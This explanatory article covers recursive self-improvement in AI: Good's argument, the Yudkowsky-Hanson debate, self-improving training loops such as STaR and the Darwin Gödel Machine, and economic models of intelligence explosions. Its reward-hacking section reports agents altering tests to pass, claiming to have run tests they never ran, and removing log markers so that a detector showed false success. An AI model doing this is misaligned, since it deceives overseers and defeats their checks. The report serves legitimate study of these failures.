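# Recursive self-improvement in frontier AI: self-accelerating research, the race between labs, and the case for sudden catastrophe or explosive growth

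## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is a process in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do more of the building. The idea is about sixty years old, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) recounts that it stayed theoretical for most of that time. By 2026, start-ups had named themselves Recursive and Ricursive Intelligence, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was publishing figures on how much of its research Claude leads. People still disagree about whether RSI has begun, partly because they define it differently.

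### How a frontier model is made

Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. Their engineers start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text and code, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. After weeks or months of this on many thousands of chips, the network can plausibly continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. The engineers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug in a program. A grader, which can be a test suite, another model or a person, scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely.

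Much of the skill lies in deciding what to train and how. Researchers come up with better training algorithms, cleaner datasets or new kinds of practice task, test them on a small model, discard most of them, and hope the rest will also work on a large one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the inputs to this work as human labour, data, and computing power ("compute") for training, for experiments and for running AI models as research help. They estimate that better algorithms reduced the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, 700-fold between 2019 and 2026.

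Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* describes the work of people who develop AI as writing code, designing experiments, analysing results and deciding what to try next. All of that happens at a computer, so an AI system could in principle take it over. AI development also needs chips and electricity, which can't be supplied by work at a computer alone.

### Good's argument

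The British statistician I. J. Good made the classic case for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965, or 1966 in some bibliographies). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called such a machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that many quotations omit.

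Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, restated the argument with three premises: there will be AI as intelligent as an average human, soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He called the third premise the key claim, and Good's reasoning supports it. If people built the machine, and the machine is a better designer than people, then it can build something better than itself, and its successor can do the same.

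The word "better" does not specify how much better. If a chain of machines gains ten points, then five, then two and a half, and so on, it keeps improving forever, but its total gain never reaches twenty points. An explosion requires each gain in a designer's intelligence to bring a comparable gain in the intelligence of what it designs. Chalmers calls this assumption the "proportionality thesis", in a passage quoted in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good's argument depends on this assumption, which is a claim about how hard AI research becomes as the easy discoveries run out, so no definition of intelligence can settle it. Cunningham and colleagues single out Good's word "unquestionably" for this reason: if ideas get harder to find, or the loop stalls because it lacks some input, fully automated research might not cause an explosion.

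Chalmers's conclusion also holds only "absent defeaters". A machine able to design its successor may never do so, because a disaster intervenes, it lacks the inclination, or people stop it.

### Could one project outgrow the world?

Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may have coined it. In his early writing, as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, the improvement has to increase the system's ability to improve, not just its performance at its job.

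His 2008 blog post *Recursion, Magic* illustrates the difference with an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into faster machine code. Suppose the compiler is run on itself, becomes 20 per cent faster, and uses the time saved to look for more speed-ups. The next round brings the total gain to 24 per cent and the one after to 24.8. The total never passes 25 per cent, however many times the compiler improves itself.

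The post was part of a long online debate with the economist Robin Hanson, collected in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose staff use their tools to improve their tools, keep the best improvements secret, and plan to emerge only when their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. He pointed out that tools have always helped to make other tools, and that bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three such bursts in human history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

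Hanson's real-life test case was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. His vision of the future was remarkably accurate, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are never enough, because useful tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He thought that a leader pulls away when quality depends on a few crucial design choices or when early wins help to secure later ones, and that copying, shared standards and mutual dependence narrow the gap.

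Yudkowsky accepted those factors and added "recursivity", or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own next round. He thought this helped to explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson replied that he did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. In a 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued more fully that the gains from farming, science and computers had compounded, but nobody could use them to build bigger brains or faster neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent.

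Historical analogy could not settle this central disagreement, because history contains no case of a researcher whose work was to improve their own mind. Yudkowsky himself presented the size of the returns as an open problem. Hanson also expected major change, but he doubted that a single small team would capture the gains. Yudkowsky cites a 1998 forecast by Hanson in which the world economy reaches a doubling time of between a month and a year.

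The "self" in recursive self-improvement may be a whole laboratory. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that can run through AI agents, people, automated evaluators and data centres together. Much of the earlier debate concerned a single program rewriting itself, a picture that is now dated.

### Weak and strong recursion

Because the loop includes so much, definitions of the term vary. Cunningham and colleagues found that some cover any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology, while others require a technology to have fully automated that improvement. Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) deliberately uses the broadest definition, which includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The leading companies also disagree about the definition, according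 to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

In November 2026 Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy and works at OpenAI, proposed the terms "weak recursion" and "strong recursion". Weak recursion occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys of it, and railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more railway. Ball regards this as the normal course of technology and one of the strongest forces in its history, and calls it weak only in comparison with strong recursion. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. As far as he knows, this has never happened, even with human beings, who pass on knowledge to their children but don't design their children's brains.

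Arguments go wrong when they treat evidence of weak recursion as evidence of strong recursion. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns AI on the brink of building itself* defines RSI as AI that builds the next generation without significant human intervention, then cites Claude writing over 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code as an early stage of it. A company can reach that figure while people choose every project. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and dismiss strong recursion because weak recursion is familiar. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, correctly told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. That doesn't settle whether AI could also take over directing the work.

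The confusion matters for law. Ball wants rules that keep humans in actual control of AI development, and he worries that fear of strong recursion will instead produce bans on using AI to improve AI, a practice safety researchers also rely on. His employer has an obvious interest in avoiding such bans, but the distinction does not depend on his policy views.

Ball's terms have limits. Who directs the research is a matter of degree, and an AI that receives a broad goal and writes its own list of tasks falls somewhere in between. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a five-level scale for this, proposed by researchers in China. Ball's terms also don't account for speed. He expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any yet seen, while a fully automated lab might progress slowly if its problems grew harder faster than its AI improved.

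### Three loops at three speeds

The speed of self-improvement depends partly on how long each pass through the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because growth depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge immediately had produced the same ratio on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

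The fastest self-improvement loop in AI is in software. AI systems find better algorithms, data or training methods, and the lab uses them on chips it already has. Ord notes that AI has already helped to find better optimisation algorithms and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic operation in neural networks. A small change can go from idea to use in days, but a new model usually takes months because pretraining and testing take that long.

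In a slower loop, AI designs a better chip, a factory makes it, and the chip is used to train better AI. New generations of AI chips have tended to arrive every year or two, and a finished design still takes months to manufacture. This loop inspired an early argument for runaway growth, the "speed explosion". In a version that Chalmers quotes from Yudkowsky's writing of 1996, computing speed doubles every two years of designers' working time. Once AIs are the designers, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, then three, and the infinite series finishes within four years. But this assumes that design work takes up all the time between doublings. If three of the original twenty-four months are spent on manufacturing that faster designers can't speed up, each doubling will always take at least three months.

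The slowest loop is the one in which AI helps to produce more chip factories and power stations, by designing them, running robots that build them, or earning the money that pays for them. An advanced chip factory takes years to build and equip, and large power projects often take as long. This loop could still matter a great deal over a decade. Cunningham and colleagues point out that higher economic output can pay for more compute and data when a lack of them is holding research back.

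Researchers disagree about how far software could improve without matching progress in the two physical loops. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively improve itself unless it can also enhance its hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. If he is right, factories would soon limit how fast software can improve.

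### Three claims inside one phrase

People who say that recursive self-improvement is coming may mean that AI speeds up AI research, that each speed-up leads to further ones, or that the result will be sudden and lopsided. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

It is hard to deny that AI speeds up AI research to some degree, since labs use it every day, but people disagree about how much. An engineer who writes code four times as fast does not make the lab four times as fast if experiments still have to wait for chips.

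The speed-up can feed on itself only if each improvement in AI accelerates research more than the growing difficulty of the next improvement slows it down. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) puts the threshold where these two effects balance, rather than at a particular level of intelligence. A lab could therefore get a large one-off acceleration without crossing it. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues judged from a rough calculation that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough, though they seemed to be strengthening.

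Growth that feeds on itself can still be slow. Even when it is fast, its gains can be widely shared, as in Hanson's forecast of an economy that doubles within months. The leading project pulls far ahead only if its gains compound faster than its rivals can copy them, buy them or find them independently.

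## How do self-improving training loops work?

Researchers have already built several loops in which AI improves AI software. In each one, an AI system produces attempts, a checker scores them, and the best attempts shape the next round. A loop may improve the adjustable numbers inside a model, the program that surrounds the model, an algorithm that labs use in training, or the recipe for a whole training run. People still supply part of every loop, usually the goal, the checker and the chips.

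### Training a model on its own correct answers

In the simplest loop, a model practises on questions with known answers and learns from the attempts that reach the right answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The model practised on multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as where people put their grapes just before checking out. The researchers had the answers to all 9,741 training questions but used worked reasoning for only ten.

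They showed GPT-J those ten examples and had it write out its reasoning on every training question before choosing an answer. They discarded the attempts that ended in a wrong answer, trained a fresh copy of GPT-J on the rest, and had the new model answer the questions again. They repeated this until the score stopped rising. On questions kept out of training, GPT-J scored 36.6 per cent with the ten examples alone and 68.8 per cent after the loop. Training it on the answers without any reasoning reached 60 per cent.

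An example with invented numbers shows where such a gain comes from. Suppose a model attempts each of 100 questions four times, and the questions fall into three groups.

| Questions (invented) | Attempts | Success rate before | Correct attempts kept | Success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 120 | 80% | 96 | 90% |
| 40 middling | 160 | 25% | 40 | 60% |
| 30 hard | 120 | 0% | 0 | 0% |
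| All 100 | 400 | 34% | 136 | 51% |

Before training, only 136 of the model's 400 attempts (34 per cent) are correct. The checker keeps those and discards the rest, so the training set contains only reasoning that led to a right answer. Retraining makes the successful approaches more common. Most of the gain comes from questions of middling difficulty, which the model could already solve some of the time. The only outside information comes from the answer key, which shows whether each attempt's answer is correct.

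The hard questions add nothing to the training set because the model never solved one. If that continues, the score can't pass 70 per cent, no matter how many rounds the loop runs. The score can rise further only if practice on the other questions also helps the model with the hard ones. Once it solves those even one time in a hundred, 120 attempts yield about one correct solution, which the model can train on in the next round. Zelikman and colleagues saw this kind of progress in arithmetic, where GPT-J was generally poor at adding numbers of a given length until it was good at adding numbers one digit shorter.

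The researchers also found a way for GPT-J to learn from questions it had got wrong. They showed it the correct answer, had it write reasoning that led there, and removed the hint before training it on the result. This raised its score on the everyday questions to 72.5 per cent. Other researchers had got 73 per cent by training GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger, on the answers without any reasoning.

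A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. If the invented questions had five options each, blind guessing on the 30 hard ones would add about 24 worthless solutions to the training set. In the STaR paper, making GPT-J's attempts more random to collect more right answers meant that more of the reasoning behind those answers was wrong, and the resulting models were worse. The model also needs some initial ability for the loop to work. GPT-2 couldn't start improving even on arithmetic.

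Reasoning models now learn through a more continuous version of this loop, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program does the grading and the model changes after every batch of questions. A common rule takes each reward *r*, subtracts the average reward μ and divides by the spread of the rewards σ:

(*r* − μ) / σ

In the invented example, a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, which gives correct attempts a value of about +1.4 and wrong ones about −0.7. The algorithm makes attempts with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. The model therefore learns from its failures what to avoid, but it has no correct attempt to imitate on a question it never solves.

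### A model that writes its own exercises

Someone still has to write the questions and the answer key. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model do this too. It proposes small programming exercises, solves them, and learns from both. In one type of exercise, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the correct output. The model then has to predict that output without running anything. In other exercises, it has to find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

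The reward for proposing an exercise depends on how often the model can solve it. An exercise that the model always or never solves earns nothing. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus the success rate, so an exercise solved one time in four earns 0.75. This keeps the exercises near the limit of what the model can do and makes them harder as it improves.

A 7-billion-parameter coding model from the Chinese Qwen family rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of coding and maths tests. Its maths score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. Learning to propose good exercises seems to have contributed little to these gains. In a comparison using Qwen's general-purpose model, training the model only to solve exercises raised the average from 39.8 to 45.4, and training it to propose them as well raised the average to 46.8.

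The "zero" in the name means that this stage of training used no human-written exercises. Qwen had already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code, the researchers had chosen the three types of exercise, and Python checked what was correct. Python is well suited to checking programming exercises because it can run almost any short program, but it can't check an argument about history or a plan for research.

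### An agent that rewrites its own code

A language model becomes an agent when a program around it lets it read files, run commands and act on the results. Developers can improve an agent by rewriting that program without changing the model. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the agent rewrite the program itself. Part of the name comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical AI system, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead.

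The experiment began with one agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had tools for running commands and editing files. The agent read the logs of its own attempts at a coding test, proposed a new feature for itself, and wrote the feature into a copy of its code. If the copy ran and could still edit code, it joined an archive of agents, any of which could become the parent of the next one. High scores and few offspring each raised an agent's chance of being selected. The archive kept weaker agents because a change that looks unpromising sometimes proves useful several generations later.

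Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents gave themselves better editing tools, ways to manage long inputs, and a step for reviewing their own work.

The results were worse when the original agent wrote all the modifications than when its improved descendants wrote them. This is evidence that agents that had become better at coding had also become better at improving agents.

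However, the underlying Claude model, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents stayed the same. A better program can improve a fixed model's results only so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that newer models have since come close to full marks on SWE-bench, so training a better model has raised the score much further than rewriting the agent did.

### A search for better algorithms

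AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for better algorithms, including some used to train AI. People supply a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini, Google's language model, proposes edits, the scoring program runs each new version, and Gemini then edits the versions that scored highest. In a white paper, Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method, from 1969.

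AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the model it runs on. It found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications on Google's chips, which made the operation 23 per cent faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. Gemini had therefore helped to train its own successor, but a 100-day run would finish only about a day sooner.

AlphaEvolve's search works because a computer can quickly check whether a multiplication method is correct or a program runs faster. People chose matrix multiplication as a problem worth working on, and the search is limited to problems for which someone has already defined a score. It is badly suited to ideas whose value appears only after weeks of training.

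### Agents that run training experiments

Much AI research involves ideas of that slower kind. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) built a system at Amazon that tests such ideas. Its task was to improve Nemotron, an open Nvidia model with 30 billion parameters, at the logic puzzles in a public competition.

In each round, eight identical coding agents started from the same code. One re-ran the standard recipe to show how much the scores varied by chance. Each of the others tried a different change, for example to the mix of training data or the training schedule. The agents edited the code, ran the training on a cluster of chips, fixed what broke and reported their results. Another agent summarised the reports, and a "meta agent" used the summary to write the instructions for the next round.

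Over four rounds and several weeks, the system's score on the competition leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.86. This ranked it eighth of roughly 4,000, and the best human entry at the time scored 0.87.

The agents used a practice test as a quick guide to progress. In the third round, they raised their score on it from 0.84 to 0.93, largely by getting better at one kind of puzzle, but their leaderboard score rose only from 0.84 to 0.85. The meta agent concluded that the practice test was no longer a good guide and told the next agents to look for changes that raised the leaderboard score, even if the practice score fell. In the final round, the practice score fell to 0.89 and the leaderboard score rose to 0.86.

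Shi and colleagues present this reversal as a discovery by the system, and it does look like research judgement. But they had given the meta agent instructions, which it could not edit, to trust the leaderboard over the practice test and to watch the gap between them. The system also saw its leaderboard scores between rounds, so the 0.86 isn't a clean result on unseen material. These results come from a single campaign with one model and one competition. People wrote the starting code and set a fixed evaluation method, and in the published design the trained Nemotron model never replaces the agents that trained it.

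The experiment shows that these loops become much harder to run as models grow. With a tiny model, an agent can run an experiment in five minutes and repeat it until the chance differences average out. With Nemotron, every repeat was a full training run. The Amazon team first tried specialised agents that passed unfinished work to one another, as a human team would, but unmeasured variation built up along the way until the team could no longer compare recipes fairly. Some projects keep a person involved at the expensive step. In *EvoTrainer* (2026), an agent diagnoses problems and drafts the next training run for a person to approve.

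Anthropic gives each new Claude model a small version of this work. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3×, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52×. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

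These are the company's own figures, and it warns against reading them as speed-ups of real training, because the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Experts have already spent years improving a frontier lab's training code. The comparison between Claude models is more informative, since they all faced the same task. It shows a very large improvement within a year in the part of research where someone else has set the goal and a computer can measure success.

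### Reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an AI system finds a way to score well without doing what the designers of the score wanted. A coding agent rewarded for passing tests can fix the bug, but it can also alter the tests or write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The training algorithm responds only to the score, so it reinforces whichever of these passes the tests.

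Sakana AI, a Tokyo company whose researchers helped build the Darwin Gödel Machine, reported that the system's agents sometimes claimed to have run tests they had never run. The researchers set the system to reduce these false claims, which they detected using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent removed the markers, so the detector reported success although the problem remained.

The problem with the practice test in A-Evolve-Training was milder, because no agent tampered with anything. The test tracked the real goal well at ordinary scores but badly at very high ones. In both cases, the danger grows as the loop keeps running, because each round's high scorers shape the next. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) points out that, from inside a loop, a more capable system and a changed definition of success can produce the same score. Researchers therefore need a second test that the loop has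 never used, and they have to replace it once its results start to influence the loop.

Good checkers exist for computer programs, formal proofs and games. For most other work, a person or a second AI model has to judge the answers. People are slow and can reward an answer for sounding right. A model can judge quickly, but Zhao and colleagues note that learned graders are prone to reward hacking, which is partly why they chose Python.

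Many decisions in AI research are hard to check. A lab has to judge whether a problem deserves a month of computing time, whether a surprising result is real, and whether a gain on a small model will hold on a large one. It may learn the answer only after an expensive training run, or never get a clear one. A training loop therefore can't repeat these decisions thousands of times, as it can with programming exercises.

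*MetaRSI / RSI2* compares 22 fields and finds that self-improvement loops have appeared where results are easy to check. After controlling for ease of checking, AI's capability in a field no longer makes a significant difference. The sample is small, but the pattern fits the loops described here, which nearly all depend on code, maths or puzzles with known answers. If the pattern holds, self-improvement will spread to the rest of AI research only as fast as people or AI systems can build reliable ways to check the results.

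### Five levels of self-improvement

The Chinese five-level scale mentioned earlier comes from a preprint that Duan and colleagues posted on 10 September 2026, about what it would take to build "the last AI built by humans". At the lowest level, people lead development and AI carries out improvements. At higher levels, according to Live Science, AI systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them. At Level 5, they improve the improvement process itself.

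The scale ranks systems by how much of the work AI has taken over, not by how well it does the work. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) separates the two. A system could run its whole improvement process unaided and still achieve very little. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of developing and testing each new model could outweigh its benefits. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

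Level 5 is easy to claim because every loop changes something. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) requires a system to change the improvement mechanism itself, such as its objective or its rule for selecting winners, and to keep that change for later rounds. The Darwin Gödel Machine did not meet this condition because its rules for selecting parents were fixed. Its successor, Hyperagents, can edit its own procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

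A-Evolve-Training arguably meets the condition in a small way, since its meta agent changed what the next agents should aim for, but it is unclear whether the change helped. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls for a controlled comparison in which the old and revised mechanisms start from the same point with the same resources, and the revised one produces better improvements. Shi and colleagues ran no such comparison, so the 0.01 rise in their leaderboard score after the change might have happened anyway.

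### Are these loops anything new?

Peter Bentley, the University College London professor who doubts that software can recursively improve itself without better hardware, also told Live Science that self-improving programs have been around for decades. He called the idea that AI will start generating better and better AIs by itself "nonsense". In evolutionary computation, for example, a program makes random changes to a set of candidate designs, keeps the best performers, and repeats. Engineers have found good designs this way, but none of these programs has led to runaway self-improvement.

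An evolutionary program that finds a better antenna still makes its next changes by the same random method, because a good antenna doesn't help design antennas. The agents in A-Evolve-Training instead read the results of an experiment, form a view of why it failed, and write the code for the next one. They also run on language models, the same kind of system that their experiments improve, so a better language model could become a better researcher.

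This already happens to some extent at Anthropic, where Claude helps to develop later versions of Claude while people choose the goals. Bentley mainly doubts whether AI can do the research needed for a more powerful successor without those people. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) raises the same doubt and predicts that improvements requiring new ideas will remain human work for the foreseeable future. It compares self-improving AI to the attempt to make self-replicating life from ordinary chemistry. After seventy years, biologists can produce many of the components but not a self-sustaining living system.

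In response to this kind of objection, Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. It says most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, work that Claude does well. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up research a great deal before producing any major ideas of its own. Bentley could accept that and still expect no runaway, because the routine improvements might run out before the next breakthrough.

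## When would faster research feed on itself?

Economists use a standard model to study whether research ability grows faster than problems get harder. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe how an economy produces new ideas. Researchers have since adapted it to AI software, usually by assuming that a lab's stock of chips stays fixed while its algorithms improve.

### Work against workforce

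The model links two quantities. Software efficiency, *S*, measures how much a lab gets out of a given amount of computing. If a better algorithm lets the lab run the same AI system on half the chips, *S* has doubled. Cumulative research effort, *R*, is all the research done so far, counted for example in researcher-years. The returns to research effort, *r*, connect them: whenever *R* doubles, *S* doubles *r* times. With suitable units,

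*S* = *R*^*r*

Doubling all the research ever done makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient at *r* = 1.5, but only 1.6 times as efficient at *r* = 0.7.

A lab with a fixed human staff slows down under this rule, whatever the value of *r*. If it has taken ten years to get this far, the next doubling of *R* takes another ten years and the one after that twenty. The lab has to keep hiring to maintain a steady pace.

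Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. When *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the lab adds research effort twice as fast. The rate at which *R* grows is therefore proportional to *S*, which is *R*^*r*:

d*R*/d*t* ∝ *R*^*r*

Whether this speeds up or slows down depends on whether the work or the workforce grows faster. Doubling *S* requires *R* to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. Since the workforce has also doubled, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

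At *r* = 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.59 times as much work, but twice as many workers finish it in 0.79 times as long. At *r* = 0.7, it takes 2.69 times as much work, so twice as many workers need 1.35 times as long. At *r* = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last.

| *r* | Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings until the pace is ten times higher | Time this takes, in lengths of the first doubling |
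|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.69× | 1.35× | never | never |
| 1.0 | 2.00× | 1.00× | never | never |
| 1.2 | 1.78× | 0.89× | 20 | 8.3 |
| 1.5 | 1.59× | 0.79× | 10 | 4.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.44× | 0.72× | 7 | 3.2 |

Below the threshold, AI keeps improving its own software, but ever more slowly. At *r* = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes more than fourteen times as long as the first. Above the threshold, the exact value of *r* matters a lot. At *r* = 1.9, progress is ten times faster once the software has become about 130 times as efficient. At *r* = 1.2, the same speedup requires the software to become about a million times as efficient, and there may not be that much improvement left to find.

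### The infinite end point

When *r* is above 1, the formula eventually gives an absurd answer. At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings takes only 4.85 times as long as the first. If the first takes four and a half months, the 31st takes about three hours, the 61st takes about eleven seconds, and the lab completes infinitely many doublings in under 22 months.

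Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Chips carry out a finite number of steps per second, some experiments have to finish before others can begin, and any task needs some computing. One of these limits, or one nobody has thought of, must end the acceleration before the date at which the formula gives infinite progress. The formula doesn't predict which limit it will be or how much progress will come first.

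The model could still be right about the earlier part of the curve. Exponential growth describes a young animal population well, although overcrowding eventually stops it. Ord argues that a curve heading for infinity might similarly fit AI progress for only a short time and still cover an enormous range of capabilities. The human population has grown in roughly this way. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that the population's growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to its size over the last million years.

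Ord also shows that progress can accelerate indefinitely without becoming infinite at a finite date. In one of his examples, the second doubling takes roughly 1/2 as long as the first, the third 1/3 as long, the fourth 1/4, and so on. The doublings keep getting shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so the lab never completes infinitely many of them. Growth is still faster than any exponential. In terms of the simple model, this happens if *r* starts above 1 and falls towards 1 without reaching it. The prediction of infinite progress by a finite date therefore comes from holding *r* constant, and an argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need that prediction.

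### How researchers estimate *r*

Nobody has observed a lab in which AI does all the research, so estimates of *r* come from research done by people. In principle, *r* is simple to estimate by dividing the number of times software efficiency has doubled over some period by the number of times research effort has doubled over the same period.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated *r* using figures for OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so research input doubled about 1.66 times a year. They assumed software efficiency tripled each year, which is 1.59 doublings. Dividing 1.59 by 1.66 gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

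That answer depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. By some recent estimates, software efficiency doubles every four and a half months, or 2.67 times a year. With that figure and the same research input, *r* is 1.6. Two reasonable estimates of recent progress therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether it would accelerate or fizzle out.

Ho and Whitfill work at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and has produced most of the published estimates. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), an earlier Epoch paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, covered several kinds of software, including computer vision, reinforcement learning, the chess program Stockfish, SAT solvers and linear programming. SAT solvers look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a logical formula, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints. Ho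 and Whitfill later added language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort.

| Field | Range for *r*, 2024 paper | Range for *r*, 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | – | 1.07–3.21 |
| SAT solvers | 1.28–6.90 | – |
| Linear programming | 0.25–3.10 | – |
| Computer chess | 0.825 (single estimate) | – |

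Each range covers 90 per cent of the probability under the statistical model. The central estimates in the 2025 article run from about 1.2 to 1.9, which supports the case for an explosion, but most of the ranges also include values well below 1. Chess has by far the best data, because players have measured the strength of chess programs for years, and its estimate is below 1. Erdil and colleagues also found that dividing growth rates, as in the OpenAI example, probably overstates the returns for chess by a lot.

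The number of papers is a weak measure of research effort. The Transformer uses "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind it. Counting all computer vision papers would add a lot of work that never helped language models. Omitting research matters when it grew at a different rate from the research counted. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in the labs, so including it would lower the measured growth in effort and raise *r*.

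The measure of progress is no better. Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for language models, whereas each version of a chess program has a strength rating. They had to assume that language model software had improved at a constant pace, although they suspect that reasoning models may have sped it up.

### Tenfold within a year and a half

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues published the best-known forecast built on these estimates, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They write that if *r* stayed at about 1.2 to 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

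The supplement to the paper gives the calculation, which uses a fuller version of the model:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *A* is software quality, *E* is the amount of research labour, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work at once. The returns to research effort are λ divided by β. The simple model above is the case where λ is 1, so twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast.

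Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for the three fields of AI, which gave a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, and so an *r* of about 1.39. They again assumed that the AI workforce grows in proportion to software quality. Each doubling then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, a factor of 2^(β − λ), and the pace is ten times higher after about eight and a half doublings. They rounded this up to nine, assumed the first doubling takes four and a half months, and calculated a total of 17 months.

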